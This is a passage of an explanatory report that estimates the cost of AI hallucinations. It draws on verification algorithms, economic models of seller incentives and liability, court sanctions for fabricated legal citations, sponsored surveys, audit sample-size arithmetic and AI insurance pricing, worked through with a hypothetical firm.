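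The algorithm sends the oracle a small random share of the answers it has already accepted or rejected, as well as the uncertain ones, because otherwise the bad answers it accepted would never be detected. Hajihashemi and Shen prove limits on both error rates that hold even if the questions change over time, and show that the average loss approaches that of the best single verifier. They report that with two verifiers, on mathematical, logical and factual questions, the algorithm was cheaper and more accurate than an earlier method that used either verifier alone.

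The hypothetical firm probably has too few questions to benefit much from the method. Suppose a cheap verifier accepted 900 of the firm's 1,000 answers a year, 1.6% of those accepted were wrong, and the firm sent a random 5% of the accepted answers to the consultant. The 45 audits would cost $1,890 and include fewer than one wrong answer on average. The consultant, who is wrong 3% of the time, would on average make more mistakes in the audits than there were wrong answers to find. The method suits a company with very many answers and a reliable way to find the truth about some of them. It counts every wrong acceptance equally, so a firm with a few very expensive errors would have to include the severity of each error in the loss.

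### Sellers who could lose a customer

The seller of an AI service could check the answers itself and charge for it. Customers usually can't see whether it has, which gives the seller a reason to skip the work. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a market in which the fear of losing customers deters sellers from doing so.

In their model, sellers buy answers from AI developers and resell them. A customer pays a fixed price each period, and the seller secretly chooses how much effort, x, to put into verification. Effort lowers the error rate from its starting level, h₀, to:

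- h = h₀ × exp(−βx)

A customer who gets a wrong answer notices and leaves for good. The seller therefore verifies only if:

- cost of verification ≤ δ × (h₀ − h) × value of keeping the customer

δ is how much the seller values money in the next period relative to money now. If δ is zero, future business is worth nothing to the seller, so it doesn't verify, and competition pushes the price down to what the seller pays the AI developer.

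In the paper's numerical example, the cheaper of two AI models costs the seller 0.05 per answer and is wrong 20% of the time. x units of effort cost x²/8, β is 0.7 and δ is 0.95, so one unit of effort costs 0.125 and cuts the error rate to 9.9%. A seller that skips this effort saves 0.125 but raises its chance of losing the customer by about ten percentage points. It will make the effort only if keeping the customer is worth at least 1.31.

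To make a customer worth that much, the seller has to charge at least 0.36, which covers 0.05 for the AI model, 0.125 for verification and 0.19 in profit. If customers bargained the profit away, they would lose the verification too, because a seller that earned nothing from them would have no reason to keep them.

Iyidogan and Ozkes prove that verification rises with the share of customers for whom errors are especially harmful, and suggest that fields such as law and medicine will get more carefully checked services at higher prices. In their model, all customers in a market buy the same service, so those with little at stake also pay for the extra checking. In their example, once more than about 26% of customers have a lot at stake, sellers switch to a more expensive AI model that is wrong 13% of the time before verification.

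One figure in the example appears to be wrong. The paper puts the error rate below 2% when effort levels off at about 1.97, but its formula gives about 5% for the cheaper AI model and 3% for the other. The proofs don't depend on this figure.

### When customers don't notice

The incentive depends on customers noticing errors. The paper assumes they notice every error, but its price formula is easy to extend to customers who notice only some. The figures in the table are still for the cheaper AI model and one unit of effort.

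| Share of errors that customers notice | Lowest price at which the seller verifies |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.43 |
| 25% | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.95 |
| 0% | None |

The price rises because a seller who is unlikely to be caught needs a bigger profit to make honesty worthwhile. In the example, a customer with little at stake gains 1 from a right answer and loses 1.5 from a wrong one, so the service is worth at most 0.75 to them at this level of effort. If customers noticed fewer than about one error in seven, the price would exceed 0.75 and these customers wouldn't buy.

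Customers may well miss that many. Students who got no feedback kept trusting an advisor that had been wrong every time, and participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. Customers do discover some errors, as Moffatt did when the airline refused the refund, but a seller that discounts the future will care less about a customer it might lose in three months.

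The model also assumes that the customer leaves after a single error. With a 5% error rate, the hypothetical firm would leave after 20 answers on average and go back to paying the consultant $42 a question instead of losing $20. It would do better to stay, and a seller that knew this would have less incentive to verify its answers. But the model also assumes that new customers know nothing about a seller's past. If error rates were published or customers could see each other's complaints, the seller could lose many sales over one discovered error, which would strengthen its incentive to verify.

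### Who should be liable?

The prospect of losing customers gives an AI developer little reason to prevent errors that hurt someone else, such as a doctor's patient or a lawyer's client. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models how legal liability could strengthen that incentive. An expert chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as settling a case or going to trial. The risky action benefits the expert but may seriously harm a client. An AI system advises on whether the risk is worth taking. Its advice is correct when the system is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but the expert can't see how much it has spent. The expert can pay for an imperfect check that may reveal a hallucination.

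If the expert is liable for the harm, they have the right incentives to choose between the actions and to check the advice, but the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert has less reason to check and may use the system partly to shift the blame. An expert who cares about reputation may instead avoid the system when the developer is liable, knowing that they won't check its advice carefully and that a bad outcome would still reflect on them.

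De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable is better only when checks are essential and the expert would skip them without liability. Once the AI becomes accurate enough to use without checks, the developer should be liable instead.

They also find that better technology can make things worse, as the hypothetical firm illustrates. Suppose its mistakes harm its clients, and it bears only 40% of each $400 loss through damages and lost reputation. The $5 check prevents an average loss of $16 per answer, which saves the firm $6.40, so employees check, and the total cost to the firm and its clients is $9 an answer. If a new version of the AI system is wrong only 3% of the time, the check saves the firm $3.84, less than the $5 it costs. Employees stop checking, and the total cost rises to $12 an answer, when with checks it would have fallen to $7.40.

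Better checks can also lead the developer to invest less in reducing errors. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, halving the 5% error rate would save it $10 per answer when nobody checks, but only $2 when employees check and catch 80% of errors.

These figures suggest dividing the damages between the firm and the developer. The firm has reason to check as long as it bears more than about 31% of the loss, and a court could make the developer pay the rest. The paper mainly compares rules that make one side or the other liable. To find a division that works, a court would need to know the error rate, the detection rate and the cost of checking.

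A third rule in the paper makes the developer liable only if the expert checked the advice. This gives both sides a reason to act. With this rule available, the expert alone should be liable in only a few situations, mainly when reputation hardly affects the expert's choices. Developers can also accept liability voluntarily. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers who were sued for copyright infringement over material its AI software generated. Going by the paper's model, such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to preventing the problem.

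All of this assumes that experts know roughly how accurate the system is, update their beliefs correctly and check whenever checking is worthwhile. Most participants in the web-search experiment either always checked or never did. If professionals behave the same way, liability will reduce harm only if it gets those who never check to start. The conditional rule also requires proof that the expert checked. A browser log like the one in that experiment could show that a lawyer opened a page, but not that the lawyer read it.

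## What do recorded losses show?

Lawyers who filed AI answers without checking them have left an unusually detailed public record of the losses that confident errors can cause. Court filings are open to the public, the other side has a reason to look for mistakes in them, and judges explain in writing what went wrong.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about false AI-generated material, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). As Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, he generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on such material, though he also includes a few unconfirmed allegations.

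Most of these cases seem to have ended without a recorded payment. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026. Only 158 (27%) had a dollar figure above $1, with a median of $3,000. An earlier listing by Charlotin of 50 decisions from April 2026 included six with a monetary penalty, ranging from $1,000 to $8,044. In Canada, 42% of 284 decisions ended in a warning and 35% in no recorded sanction, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

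The consequences differ widely even among the best-known US cases:

| Case | Recorded payment | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca (2023) | $5,000 | Letters of explanation to the client and to judges |
| Fletcher v. Experian (2026) | $2,500 | – |
| Lnu v. Blanche (2026) | $2,500 from each of two lawyers | Six-month suspensions |
| United States v. Farris (2026) | None | The lawyer lost the case and any pay for work already done |
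| Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue (2026) | $38,877.59 | The client lost by default |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (2025–26) | $110,204.38 | – |

These sums are poor estimates of severity because they depend partly on what the lawyers did after someone noticed the error. In Fletcher, the court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The lawyers in Mata first stood by their invented cases and gave the court copies of them that ChatGPT had also written. Other misconduct can also raise the total. In a case described in National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*, the judge gave three independent reasons for sanctioning each motion, so nobody can tell how much of the penalty was for the AI errors.

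The payments also leave out some of the largest losses. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief in Flycatcher didn't exist. The lawyer kept filing false citations after a warning, and the court entered judgment against his client. The $38,877.59 covers fees and costs, but not whatever the client lost in the judgment. Courts sometimes make these errors too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi judge's order, drafted with AI by a law clerk, that contained an invented precedent and statements from fictitious people. An appeals court later threw out the injunction in that lawsuit and sent the case to another judge, but nobody estimated the cost of the wasted work.

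Opponents bear costs too. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that one court ordered a lawyer to pay the other side more than $55,000 for time spent dealing with AI fabrications. Without that order, the opponents would have lost the same hours, but no payment would have been recorded.

ComplexDiscovery put penalties for the first quarter of 2026 at about $145,000, of which about $109,700 came from Oregon and $30,000 from a federal appeals court. A few cases account for most of the total, as in the earlier example of rare, large losses. The tally seems incomplete, because it includes only $250 for February, when the Fletcher court imposed $2,500.

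### Is the number of cases falling?

Charlotin logged 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth by late November. He told Robert that better AI models and tools explain most of the decline.

Some of the drop from the first quarter to the third may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The database had about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). November's total included 944 decisions from before 2026, so he must have added roughly 230 of these after the December 2025 count. The third quarter would need only 23% more cases to match the first quarter's current count.

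Errors may also have become harder to spot. A quick search can show that a case doesn't exist, but noticing that a brief misdescribes a real one takes careful reading. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 84% of them, and all five models tested struggled with the subtler kinds. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison in which citation errors didn't consistently decline over eight generations of ChatGPT models. But the newest model it names, GPT-5.1, dates from 2025, so better models could still explain a decline in 2026.

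Even a complete count of cases wouldn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* points out that the US federal courts don't have standard data on how often AI misuse leads to sanctions. Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

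The missing denominator also makes it hard to compare groups. People without lawyers account for 59% of the US entries and 64% of the 100 British entries that Lee (2026) compiled in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. They may make more mistakes than lawyers, use AI more, or get caught more often. Lee warns that his figures don't establish comparative error rates, and that some entries are only suspected AI errors.

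### Work that a client paid for

A report that Deloitte's Australian firm wrote for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations cited non-existent academic papers and included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025). The contract was worth about A$440,000. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22%.

The refund is a poor measure of the harm, because Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee, an amount that didn't depend on how much harm the errors did. A department spokesman said that the substance of the report stood and that its recommendations hadn't changed, according to a press article reproduced by RealKM (2025). If so, the errors changed no decision, and the loss was mainly the time people spent finding and correcting them. A critic quoted in the same article thought that nobody could trust the recommendations,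 because AI had done the core analysis. If he was right and the government followed bad advice, the loss could exceed the price of the whole contract.

The public also learned of this refund because the client was a government department. A private client that found invented references could settle without disclosing it.

### Advice on health and money

To tie a loss to a wrong answer, an investigator needs a record of the answer, evidence that someone acted on it, and evidence of the harm that resulted. A court filing often shows both the answer and its use, and the judge's order shows the harm. Private conversations about health or money rarely leave such a record.

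In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, the finance professor Pawan Jain gives the invented example of a retired woman who asks a chatbot when to claim her state pension and how to move her savings. Its confident answer ignores her husband's poor health, and following it raises her health insurance premiums two years later. She may never connect the increase with the chatbot. Jain compares financial advice to a doctor's recommendation because the person receiving either often can't tell whether it was good, sometimes for years. A patient who gets worse after following a chatbot's advice might have got worse anyway.

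### Three surveys and their sponsors

Surveys can capture losses that never reach court, but companies with something to sell paid for the three that follow. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a survey by GWI. Paligo (2026) published its own, and Jain cites one by Pearl.com.

| Survey | Who answered | Main finding | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWI | UK business leaders | 56% had made a major decision on an AI insight that proved wrong or misleading | Survey data about consumers |
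| Paligo, 2026 | 411 people involved in decisions about company AI or the information it uses | 14% reported direct financial loss or revenue impact in the past year | Systems that keep company documents accurate and current |
| Pearl.com, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice | A platform for professional services |

Each sponsor benefits from the problem its survey describes. GWI's founder recommends grounding AI in "fresh, representative evidence from real people at scale", which is roughly what his company sells. Paligo's chief executive blames most AI errors on outdated or badly managed content. Pearl.com gains if people decide they still need a professional. The findings may still be accurate, but they deserve a closer look.

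GWI's 56% is the share of leaders who had made a wrong decision, whether or not it lost them money. According to ITPro, 26% reported financial losses as a result (the article mistakenly calls this "more than half"). The article doesn't give the sample size or say whether the 26% refers to all the leaders or only to those who had made a wrong decision. If it refers only to those who had made a wrong decision, about 15% of all the leaders reported losses.

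Pearl.com's figure is hard to reconcile with another survey that Jain cites. The Pew Research Center, which doesn't sell advice or AI, found in 2025 that 34% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT. If 19% of all adults had lost more than $100 to a chatbot's financial advice, they would equal more than half the number who had ever used ChatGPT. The use of other chatbots could explain part of the discrepancy, but it is more likely that Pearl.com's respondents used AI more than the average adult, or that some of them blamed the chatbot for losses with other causes.

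ITPro also mentions a survey by ISC2, a membership body that certifies cybersecurity professionals. About nine in ten respondents said that actions recommended by AI had led to incorrect outcomes, and 63% said they often reviewed AI output because they doubted its accuracy. ISC2 has a less obvious reason than the other sponsors to exaggerate AI errors, although it benefits when employers want trained people to check for them. The figures suggest that errors are common but don't show how much they cost.

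### Why none of this gives a cost per answer

The hypothetical firm, with 50 wrong answers and $20,000 of losses a year, would report a direct financial loss in Paligo's survey, and so would a company that acted on ten answers and lost $1 million. Calculating an expected loss per answer would require data on how much each company lost and how many answers it acted on.

The loss per answer implied by Pearl.com's result depends heavily on how many answers each person acted on. If 19% of people lost at least $100, the average loss was at least $19 a person, counting those who lost nothing. That is at least $1.90 an answer if each person acted on ten answers, or 1.9 cents if each acted on 1,000. The result sets no upper limit on the average, since "more than $100" could mean $101 or $100,000.

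Respondents decide for themselves what caused a loss, and they can easily be wrong. They may blame bad advice for a sensible investment that lost money, or overlook it when a foolish one made a profit. The surveys also don't cover what people would have done without AI. Someone who lost $200 on a chatbot's suggestion might have lost $500 on a friend's. At the hypothetical firm, the consultant's mistakes cost $12 a question, but a survey about AI errors wouldn't record them.

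Jain thinks Pearl.com's figure is probably too low because people can report only the losses they noticed. That is a good reason to expect some undercounting, especially with tax or pension advice. But blaming a chatbot for ordinary investment losses raises the figure, and so does surveying unusually heavy users. Nobody has measured these biases, so the figure could be too high or too low.

News reports also distort the picture, because a large fine is more newsworthy than a warning. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) bases its account of financial harm on reported cases. Its legal examples include a $5,000 fine, a $1,000 donation with additional costs, and a $31,000 fine for a California law firm. These three average more than $12,000 a case, but nearly three-quarters of the US lawyer entries that Vaquill counted had no dollar figure.

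### Money lost and time spent

Of the 334 people in Paligo's survey who had encountered errors, 51% said a typical one took at least five employee hours to investigate, verify and correct. The company pays for those hours even if the error causes no other loss. But people probably don't think of a mistake they fixed in ten seconds as an "issue", so the figure may describe only the more troublesome errors. Many of the answers must also be guesses, because only 27% of all respondents said their organisation measured the time spent on verification.

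Suppose also that the hypothetical firm's employees cost $40 an hour, so that five hours of their time would cost $200. If every wrong answer the firm acted on took five hours to correct and also lost the firm $400, the expected cost of acting on an unchecked answer would rise from $20 to $30. But if the $400 already included the staff time, adding the $200 would count it twice.

Time spent checking needs to be counted separately because employees also check answers that turn out to be right. At this wage, the firm's $5 check takes about seven and a half minutes, or 125 hours a year for all 1,000 answers. Paligo's question covers the combined time spent checking and correcting wrong answers, but not the time spent checking right ones.

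### Losses alongside benefits

Even if each mistake took five hours to correct, acting on AI answers without checking them would cost the hypothetical firm $30 an answer, compared with $48 for the consultant, whose mistakes would also need correcting. The firm could therefore report frequent errors, lost money and many hours of correction, and still save $18,000 a year by using AI instead of the consultant.

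Real users can also benefit from a system that is often wrong. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, when people rejected the model's multiple-choice answers, they did slightly worse than if they had accepted them, even though most of the rejected answers were wrong.

In GWI's survey, 81% of UK business leaders said AI was an everyday tool, although 84% had seen it do some harm in their business. Their continued use suggests many think its benefits outweigh the harm. They could be mistaken, since the savings are easier to see than the errors nobody catches. Paligo states that its survey didn't measure AI's net effect on productivity.

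Errors don't always change the result, either. In Hill v. Foundation Media, a judge questioned a citation and several quotations in a brief for the defendant and asked whether they came from unchecked AI use. According to Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026), he imposed no sanctions after hearing from the lawyers, and he had already dismissed the case against their client. The dismissal doesn't show that AI helped, but a simple count of AI errors wouldn't distinguish this case from Flycatcher, where the client lost by default.

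## What data and models would a credible estimate need?

A firm can record how many AI answers its employees acted on and what would have happened without those answers. Fines, refunds and surveys leave out both. With these records, the firm can calculate its expected loss and find out which of its remaining guesses affect the result most.

### Nine quantities

The firm needs each of these figures separately for each type of question, because error rates, stakes and checking habits all differ between types.

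| Quantity | Feasible source | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | Usage logs | Logs miss personal accounts and include answers nobody read |
| Error rate at each level of stated confidence | Expert audits of randomly chosen answers | Experts make mistakes, and a confident answer may sway them |
| Share acted on | Follow-up of random decisions, with flags shown at random to measure their effect | People misremember what they based a decision on |
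| Checking rate | Browser and document logs | Opening a page isn't the same as reading it, and phone calls leave no trace |
| Detection rate | Known errors planted among real answers | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Severity | Follow-up of wrong answers that people acted on | The largest losses are too rare to appear in most samples |
| Delay before discovery | Dates of the answer, the action and the discovery | Errors that nobody has found have no discovery date |
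| Correlation between errors | Audits grouped by topic, date and model version | Small audits miss clusters |
| Fallback's results | Questions sent to the fallback at random | If employees choose, the fallback gets the hardest questions |

Random selection matters most for estimating the error rate. If the firm counted only the errors that someone complained about, it would miss the ones nobody noticed.

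A firm can also estimate its detection rate without planting errors, by having two people check the same answers independently. Suppose an employee finds 40 errors, the consultant finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The employee caught 24 of the consultant's 30, which suggests that the employee detects 80% of errors and that there are 50 in total. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, both people will miss them, and the true detection rate will be lower.

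Recorded losses are too low when errors are discovered late. Air Canada admitted its chatbot's mistake in writing 89 days after Moffatt's first booking. If a firm's errors were spread evenly over the year and it took 89 days to discover each one, it would still not know about 24% of them at the end of December. The firm could correct for this by dividing its recorded losses by 0.76, though that wouldn't account for errors it never discovers.

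A firm can connect a loss to an AI answer months later only if it kept the right records. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists what an insurer would need: the prompt, any documents the system retrieved, the model version, the tools it used, who approved the result and what happened next. The list is long because the same question can get a different answer after an update or with different documents, so rerunning the prompt may not reproduce the mistake.

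### A first estimate from rough ranges

Before it has measured anything, the hypothetical firm can start with ranges. Suppose it believes that its error rate is between 2% and 10%, that its average severity is between $50 and $2,000, and that employees act on between 30% and 90% of answers without checking them. These ranges are assumptions, like the firm's other figures. With 1,000 answers a year, the expected loss from unchecked answers is:

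- yearly loss = 1,000 × error rate × severity × share acted on unchecked

The lowest values give $300 a year and the highest give $180,000. Both extremes are unlikely, because all three quantities would have to be at the same end of their ranges. A simulation shows how likely the values in between are:

1. Draw three random numbers, u, v and w, between 0 and 1.
2. Set the error rate to 2% × 5ᵘ, the severity to $50 × 40ᵛ and the share acted on unchecked to 30% × 3ʷ.
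3. Calculate the yearly loss.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times and sort the results.

For example, if u is 0.5, v is 0.25 and w is 0.8, the error rate is 4.5%, the severity is $126, the share is 72%, and the yearly loss is about $4,060.

Step 2 gives each quantity a log-uniform distribution, so ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely. For example, a severity between $50 and $100 is as likely as one between $1,000 and $2,000. This is a reasonable choice when even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

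With enough repetitions, the median yearly loss is about $7,350 and the mean is about $14,350. Nine results in ten fall between $1,050 and $51,500. That range is still very wide, so the firm needs to know which quantity to measure first. Because the loss is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the variance of that sum is easy to split up:

- variance of ln(loss) = [(ln 5)² + (ln 40)² + (ln 3)²] ÷ 12

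The top of the range is 5 times the bottom for the error rate, 40 times for average severity and 3 times for the share acted on unchecked. Severity accounts for about 78% of the variance, the error rate for 15% and the share acted on unchecked for 7%. Together, the three ranges make the highest possible loss 600 times the lowest. Knowing the firm's average severity exactly would reduce that ratio to 15, while knowing only the error rate would reduce it to 120.

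Severity accounts for the largest share of the variance only because the firm is least sure about it. If the firm knew its average severity was between $200 and $800, the error rate would account for 45% of the variance and severity for 34%.

The simulation also treats the three quantities as independent, which they may not be. Employees might check answers more often when errors would be more severe, so high severity would go with a low share of answers acted on unchecked. Running the simulation separately for each type of question would reduce this problem.

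Each result is also an expected loss, and the actual loss in a year will differ from it by chance. To include this variation, the firm can extend each run by drawing a number of errors and then a separate loss for each one, as in the insurers' compound model. It should report this chance variation separately from its uncertainty about the error rate, because more data would reduce only the latter.

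### What is the estimate worth?

A decision can be easy even when the range is wide. On these assumptions, acting on every answer unchecked would cost the firm an average of $26 per answer. Checking every answer, with the usual $5 check that catches 80% of errors, would cost about $10. The firm should therefore check everything until it learns more.

In about 28% of the simulated cases, errors are so rare or cheap that the checks cost more than they save. Knowing the exact error rate and severity would save the firm about $580 a year on average, because it could skip the checks in those cases. If the firm only wants to decide whether to check everything, a better estimate is worth at most that much a year. The firm has more reason to pay for one if it wants to buy insurance, set money aside or find out which types of question it can leave unchecked.

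### How many answers to audit

Suppose the firm audits 200 randomly chosen answers and finds ten errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 2.4% to 9.0%, which is hardly narrower than the firm's original guess. To get within one percentage point of a true rate of 5%, it would need to audit about 1,800 answers, or nearly two years' worth. Finding the error rate at each level of stated confidence would take a sample of that size at every level.

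Severe errors need even larger audits. If they occur at a rate r, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the firm has to find none in a sample large enough to make this chance 5%:

- n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this rule to show that certifying a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion test runs without a failure. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), an AI tool turned plain-language descriptions into formal engineering models. All 604 cases eventually passed the formal checks, but the failure rate could still be up to about 0.5%, and that limit holds only for cases like those tested.

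To conclude that at most 1 in 2,000 answers contains a severe error, the hypothetical firm would need to audit about 6,000 answers, or six years' worth, and find no severe errors. If its auditors catch only 80% of severe errors, it would need to audit about 7,500.

The firm is unlikely to find no severe errors in 6,000 answers unless such errors are much rarer than 1 in 2,000. For an 80% chance of finding none, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 27,000.

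An audit that finds no severe errors also puts an upper bound only on how often they happen. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that bounding the overall risk also requires a model of what failures cost. If the firm audited 1,000 answers and found no severe errors, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At $35,050 per severe error, the expected loss would then be $105 an answer, five times the firm's usual estimate.

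The firm can reduce the number of audits if it knows where severe errors can occur. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* proposes proving that most cases are safe and testing only the rest. Suppose only one in ten of the firm's questions involves enough money to cause a severe loss. The firm then needs to show that fewer than 1 in 200 of the answers to those questions are severely wrong, which takes about 600 audits. Auditing becomes much cheaper but no faster, because the firm gets only 100 such questions a year.

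Another method, importance sampling, more often tests the questions a model is most likely to get wrong, then weights the results to correct for this. An answer with a 50% chance of being audited counts as two answers, and one with a 2% chance counts as fifty. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used importance sampling to compare models on school mathematics problems that they almost always solve. On one type of problem, gpt-oss-20b failed about once in 3,900 attempts and Qwen2.5-Math-7B about once in 1,600. The method reduces the testing needed most when failures are concentrated in a few kinds of question. It would help little if a firm's severe errors turned up in unexpected places.

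*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies methods that split a rare event into less rare stages. If 1 in 100 answers shows a warning sign, and 1 in 20 of those turns into a severe error, the overall rate is 1 in 2,000. Estimating the rate for each stage takes far fewer tests than estimating the overall rate directly. But this requires a reliable warning sign, and the methods can badly underestimate the rate, so that real failures are missed, or badly overestimate it, so that audits are wasted.

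### Insuring without a claims history

Insurers face the same shortage of data, and they can't wait six years to set a price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains how insurers could price cover for AI agents now. It starts with the same product of severity, probability and usage, but each part comes from a different source.

Insurers can estimate severity from records of similar losses that didn't involve AI. Bad financial advice can cost a client as much when it comes from an employee as from a chatbot. The hypothetical firm could do the same by looking up what the consultant's past mistakes cost. To find out how large a loss could get, insurers can hire testers to attack the system and record the worst thing they can make it do.

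Records of losses from human error may understate the size of an AI loss. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out that an employee's bad email reaches one customer, while a chatbot's bad answer may reach thousands before anyone notices.

Testers estimate the probability of failure by running the system on realistic tasks and counting how often it fails. Trout and colleagues prefer this to industry averages because two companies using the same model can have very different error rates, depending on their documents, instructions and safeguards. Insurers usually estimate usage from a company's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues would instead use telemetry, data that the AI provider collects automatically, such as how many requests a customer makes and which model version answers them.

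Their price formula then adjusts the expected loss for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once:

- premium = severity × probability × usage × system factor × industry factor × shared-loss factor ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose the hypothetical firm acted on every answer without checking it, with its usual expected loss of $20,000 a year. Assuming system and industry factors of 1, a shared-loss factor of 1.2 and a profit margin of 10%, full cover would cost $26,667. On average, the firm would pay more in premiums than it got back in claims.

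Insurance could still be worth buying if a $35,050 loss would otherwise close the firm. In the earlier example, checking every answer without insurance cost $29 an answer, including the cost of closure. If the firm also insured the remaining $4,000 of expected losses on the same terms, it would pay about $10.33 an answer. This assumes that the insurer pays in full and fast enough to keep the firm open, and that the firm keeps checking answers once the insurer bears the losses.

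Trout and colleagues propose a way to set prices but give little evidence that those prices would match actual losses. Several of them work for insurers or brokers, and Trout's company sells AI insurance. They acknowledge that the risk of many simultaneous losses is the hardest part to price. Just three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

### Pricing models with assumed losses

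Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, built a more detailed pricing model. They set a price for each combination of customer, task and trace, where a trace is the record of everything an agent did. Reading a file can't cause an insured loss in their model, while deleting a finance company's database can cause a very large one. The expected claim is:

- expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

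Here p is the probability of a loss, v is a discount based on how clearly the evidence shows that the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the share the customer bears. S is the severity, D is the deductible the customer pays first, and C is the most the insurer will pay.

In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, a single insurance price for all customers differed from the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, while prices based on traces differed by $569. Under the single price, simulated customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and stopped buying insurance.

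Much of this improvement comes from how the researchers built the simulation. They first drew each task's chance of failure and then generated the trace from it, so the traces were bound to be informative. The risk score ranked the simulated tasks almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95. It was much weaker on 5,000 real traces from coding agents, where a failed run scored as riskier than a successful one only about 64% of the time.

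The dollar amounts are assumptions too. Xu and colleagues assumed that customers whose agents only read files have an average of $2,000 in assets at risk, that finance teams have an average of $250,000, and that a human review costs $20 to $220. They based the size of losses on 31 public cases. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels that the model had given to real traces, which suggests the labels are sensible but doesn't test whether the dollar amounts are right. The researchers say their results aren't final insurance rates.

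*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of 300 firms over 300 days. AI agents carried out more than 68,000 office tasks in a closed test environment, and fixed rules turned their mistakes into financial losses. A language model made the firms' decisions. With insurance available, 84% of firms were using AI at the end, and an average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt. Without insurance, the figures were 75% and 4.3. The AI agents actually made the mistakes, but the researchers assumed the scale of the losses and the insurers' pricing. They ran each version only three times, so a difference of three bankruptcies is weak evidence.

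### Which losses insurance covers

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They rated hallucination as insurable because it met all six of their criteria, which include losses being independent and limited in size. The failure of a model shared by many companies did not meet all six, and they found no product that covered the combined losses from such a failure. Where insurers had taken a position, they coded 53% of cases as covered. However, they relied mainly on insurers' public statements, and they warn that the actual contracts would probably show much less cover.

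Several insurers already offer cover for hallucination, which is part of their reason for treating it as possible to price. But insurers can offer cover before they know what it will cost them, so this argument is weaker than it looks.

Other insurers are excluding AI losses. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, published optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, the broadest exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury". The hypothetical firm's losses are purely financial, so these exclusions may matter less to it than those in professional liability policies. The insurer Hamilton Select excludes any professional claim that involves the insured's use of generative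 AI.

*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that such exclusions were spreading and that most policyholders hadn't checked their cover. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some specialist insurers still offer cover but choose their customers carefully. ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?* reports that Armilla, for example, tests models before offering cover and may refuse uses such as medical diagnosis.

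These exclusions and choices will also affect future estimates, because losses that nobody can claim for never enter an insurer's records. Deductibles also keep small losses out of those records. In the earlier example of rare $35,050 losses, a hypothetical firm with a $1,000 deductible would make one claim every two years on average. The insurer would pay for about 85% of the losses but see only 1% of the errors. Its records would therefore help estimate severe losses, but they would be almost useless for estimating how often errors occur.

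### When the model changes

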